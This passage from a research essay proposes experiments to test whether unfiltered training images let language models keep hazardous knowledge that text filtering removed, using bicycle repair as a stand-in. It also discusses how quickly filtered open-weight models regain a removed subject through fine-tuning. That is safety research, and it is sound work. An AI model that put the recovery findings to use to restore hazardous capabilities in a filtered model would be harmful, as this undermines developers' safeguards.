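However, more questions don't reduce the variation between training runs. Two models trained on the same data can score differently because they started from different random parameters or saw the data in a different order. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy varied greatly, even when only the starting parameters changed. In a fine-tuning study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice the error from using a test of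 1,000 questions.

Let s be the typical variation between identical runs, k the number of runs of each model, and q the error from the limited number of questions. The error on the difference between A and B is then roughly

√(2s²/k + q²).

Suppose s is 2 points. With one run of each model and 1,500 questions, the error is about 3.3 points, and the chance of detecting the 5-point difference is about one in three. With four runs of each and 5,000 questions, the error falls to 1.7 points and the chance of detection rises to just over 80 per cent. Models C, D and E need fewer runs, because a small error in C − B hardly changes the leak fraction.

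*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used the same random seed in every run, so its results are repeatable but don't show how much they would change with another seed. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten versions of each of five small language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and identified some runs as outliers. If model A or B were an outlier, a single comparison could falsely show a leak or hide a real one.

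Researchers without the compute for many full runs can still estimate the variation between runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained the last tenth of a run three times, on different data each time. The average score over ten tests varied by just 0.2 points between the three versions, but the score on one commonsense test varied by 1.7. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring the variation between the last few saved versions of a model in a single run, which takes even less compute. Both methods miss differences that arise early in training, so they probably underestimate the total variation.

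Prediction error on text about bicycle repair would be a useful second measure, partly because it gives usable results even with small models. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters scored too low on medical exams to show whether filtering had worked, but the two could still measure its effect on prediction error. Researchers could therefore repeat the comparison many times with small models and train a few large ones for the exams.

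*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) gives a rough idea of the effect to expect. It fine-tuned four models on questions about pictures of everyday culture, and their accuracy on text-only versions of the questions rose by 1.2, 2.3, 3.8 and 8.6 points. A test that could detect only differences of 5 points or more would have missed three of these gains. Unlabelled pictures would probably produce smaller gains, because the four models had practised answering in words.

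### What each side should expect

No one on either side has published numerical predictions, so the thresholds here are suggestions. Someone who thinks images undo text filtering should expect a leak fraction of at least 20 per cent, while a sceptic should expect one close to zero. If the 95 per cent interval lay entirely above 10 per cent, the sceptic should accept that images can restore a meaningful share of a filtered subject. If it lay entirely below, the other side should accept that images restore little, at least in the kind of model tested.

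Under the assumptions of the bicycle example, eight runs of A, eight runs of B and 10,000 questions would be just enough to separate the two positions. The interval would extend about 9.5 percentage points either side of the result, so the interval around a measured leak of either zero or 20 per cent would exclude 10 per cent.

The result also depends on how common the pictures are. People photograph bicycles far more often than anything weapons-relevant, so a large leak would not prove that rare pictures matter. The researchers should train further versions of model A with only a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the bicycle pictures. If the leak disappeared as the pictures became rare, a sceptic could still reasonably doubt that unfiltered images undermine text-only filtering. Finding no leak even with all the pictures would be strong evidence for the sceptic's view, since hazardous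 pictures are presumably much scarcer.

The sceptic is most likely to be right about models trained to predict captions, so researchers should repeat the test with models that also generate images and with models that predict the next piece of a page. If the leak were near zero with captions but large with pages, both sides would be partly right, and developers would know which training method needs an image filter. A sceptic who expects no leak under any training objective should change their mind if either image generation or page prediction produces one.

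For page prediction, the bicycle pages should be tested in two versions, one with the print blanked out and one with the drawings blanked out. This would also show whether the drawings or the print produced the improvement that Zhang and colleagues found.

Model size could raise or lower the leak fraction. A larger model may learn more from a single picture, but text filtering may also remove more from it. The transfer rate in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* hardly changed with size, so the leak fraction might not either. The researchers should train models of at least three sizes. If the leak fraction rose steadily with size, a sceptic should worry even if it was small in every model tested, because the leading models are much larger.

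Small models may be unable to reveal a leak of procedural knowledge. In the block-stacking task that Wu and colleagues used, models trained on real images solved none of the problems with 5 to 12 blocks when they had 590 million active parameters or fewer. The success rate was 0.8 per cent at 874 million and 16.6 per cent at 3 billion. A model's failure to describe a long repair would therefore be weak evidence against a leak unless model C, which was trained on text about the repair, could describe it.

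The exam should include procedures of different lengths. Some questions could ask for all the steps of a repair, with separate marks for the steps and their order. Others could give every step but one and ask for the missing step, which is closer to the risk from an expert who lacks a single detail. A sceptic would expect model A to name more bicycle parts than model B but be no better at filling in steps. If A could reliably supply missing steps that only pictures showed, the sceptic's argument about procedures would fail, even if the overall leak fraction was low. If A did no better than B on those steps while C answered well, people who expect a leak should limit their claim to simple facts.

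The questions so far are text-only. The researchers should also ask the models about photographs of faulty bicycles, request drawings where possible, and report these results separately.

### Facts planted only in pictures

The full test would be expensive, but several cheaper ones could settle parts of the dispute. One is to plant invented facts in the training images of a model that someone already plans to train. Li and colleagues have done this with finished models, using about 25 pictures per fact. As precautions, they used a language model to check the captions for hints and trained the models on 10,000 unrelated written questions, so that they wouldn't fail just because the answer format was unfamiliar.

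The next step is to vary the number of pictures and to include them from the start of training. Researchers could invent 1,400 facts, divide them into seven groups of 200, and show each fact in 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 pictures, depending on its group. This would take fewer than 300,000 pictures, and training a single model would be enough to plot recall against the number of pictures. Researchers could present another set of invented facts only in written sentences. If the model recalled a fact shown in 100 pictures as often as one stated in five sentences, then 20 pictures would have about the same effect as one sentence. That ratio could replace the assumed transfer rate in the effective-dose formula.

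Some of the planted items should be procedures, such as invented knots shown in silent video or folding patterns shown in unlabelled drawings. If the model can draw, the researchers should also ask it to draw each item, to find out whether it failed to learn the item or only failed to put it into words.

People who expect a leak should predict that a model can recall a fact in words better than chance after ten pictures or fewer, while sceptics should predict that it takes hundreds. Good recall after ten pictures should persuade sceptics that rare images can matter. If the model still only guesses after 1,000 pictures and some practice with other facts, people who expect a leak should give up the claim that models can readily put into words what they learned from pictures. The result at 25 pictures favours the sceptics so far, but it comes from brief fine-tuning.

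### An audit of open datasets

An audit would show how much knowledge remains in images after text filtering. Researchers could take 2,000 pictures of bicycle repair that a text filter had failed to remove from an open collection such as OBELICS. A multimodal model would write questions about each picture, and the researchers would discard any question that a language model could answer from the text around the picture.

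The researchers would then need to check whether the answer appears in other text in the collection. Searching the whole collection for every detail would be slow, so they could put the remaining questions to a text-only model trained on the filtered text. This would somewhat overstate how much knowledge appears only in images and video, because a model can fail to learn a fact that appears in its training text. They could correct for this by searching the filtered text by hand for a small sample of the answers.

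Wu and colleagues cite VisNec, a method that compares a model's error with and without the picture to find training examples in which the picture matters. It could help sort a large collection, but it would overlook a detail that the accompanying text never mentions, so it can't replace the questions.

The middle estimate of the effective dose assumed that 10 per cent of what the hazardous pictures show appears in no text. People who doubt that unfiltered pictures undermine text-only filtering should expect the audit to put this share at 1 per cent or less, and people who think they do should expect 10 per cent or more. A result above 10 per cent would undermine the argument that people write nearly everything down, but not the argument that models transfer visual knowledge poorly. A result below 1 per cent in several subjects should persuade most people that unfiltered pictures add little.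 One subject would not be enough, because bicycle repair may be better documented in writing than laboratory skills.

### Tracing answers back to training images

If a filtered model correctly answers a question about bicycle repair, researchers can try to find out where it learned the answer. An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if a particular training example were removed or given more weight. Chen and colleagues suggest using influence functions to find the documents that contribute most to hazardous abilities. Rathi and Radford cite a study that applied them to individual tokens and found that tokens in the same document differed widely in influence.

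The same calculation for visual tokens might show whether an answer depended on a drawing, the label printed beside it, or neither. The estimates are approximate, so researchers should first test the method on planted facts, where they know which pictures contain the answer. They could then blank the most influential pictures, repeat part of the training, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

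If unfiltered images leak hazardous knowledge, they should explain many of the correct answers that model A gives and model B doesn't. Otherwise, nearly all of A's correct answers should trace back to text that the filter missed or to related subjects. Blanking a few images would help to test this. If A then lost many of its correct answers, a small number of images can matter. If it kept them, the remaining text was probably the problem, and a developer would do better to improve the text filter.

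### The cost of restoring the knowledge

A final experiment would test whether earlier exposure to pictures lets a filtered model learn the missing subject from less text. Researchers would fine-tune models A and B on the same text about bicycle repair and count how many tokens each needs to match model C.

The experiments would have to measure progress at short intervals. In *DETER* (2026), which used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, a filtered model with about 1 billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's prediction error after only 100,000 tokens of medical text. A filtered model also trained to suppress the subject needed 2.09 million tokens. The 100,000-token figure is only about twice the middle estimate of the effective dose, so images could matter more than the comparison with a 305-million-token attack suggested. But prediction error may recover quickly because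 the model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, so the experiments should also track exam scores.

A second version would use no bicycle text. The researchers would train A and B to describe harmless pictures of other subjects, then ask them about bicycles. If A improved more than B, A must have learned something from the bicycle pictures that it couldn't express before.

Sceptics should expect A and B to recover at the same rate, while those who think pictures leave useful dormant knowledge should expect A to need far fewer tokens, as the results for colours and shapes in the CLEVR experiment suggest. If A needed less than half as much text as B, or recovered part of the subject without any text, sceptics should stop treating a low score at release as proof that an open-weight model is safe. If the two models recovered equally fast in repeated runs, the other side should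 drop its claim about dormant knowledge.

Researchers could first try this test without pretraining new models by using the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released. They would attach an image encoder and continue training on images, once with images related to the missing subject and once without them. The subject missing from the filtered models is closer to real hazards than bicycle repair, so researchers would have to choose the images carefully. Because the models would see images only late in training, a positive result would be more informative than a negative one.
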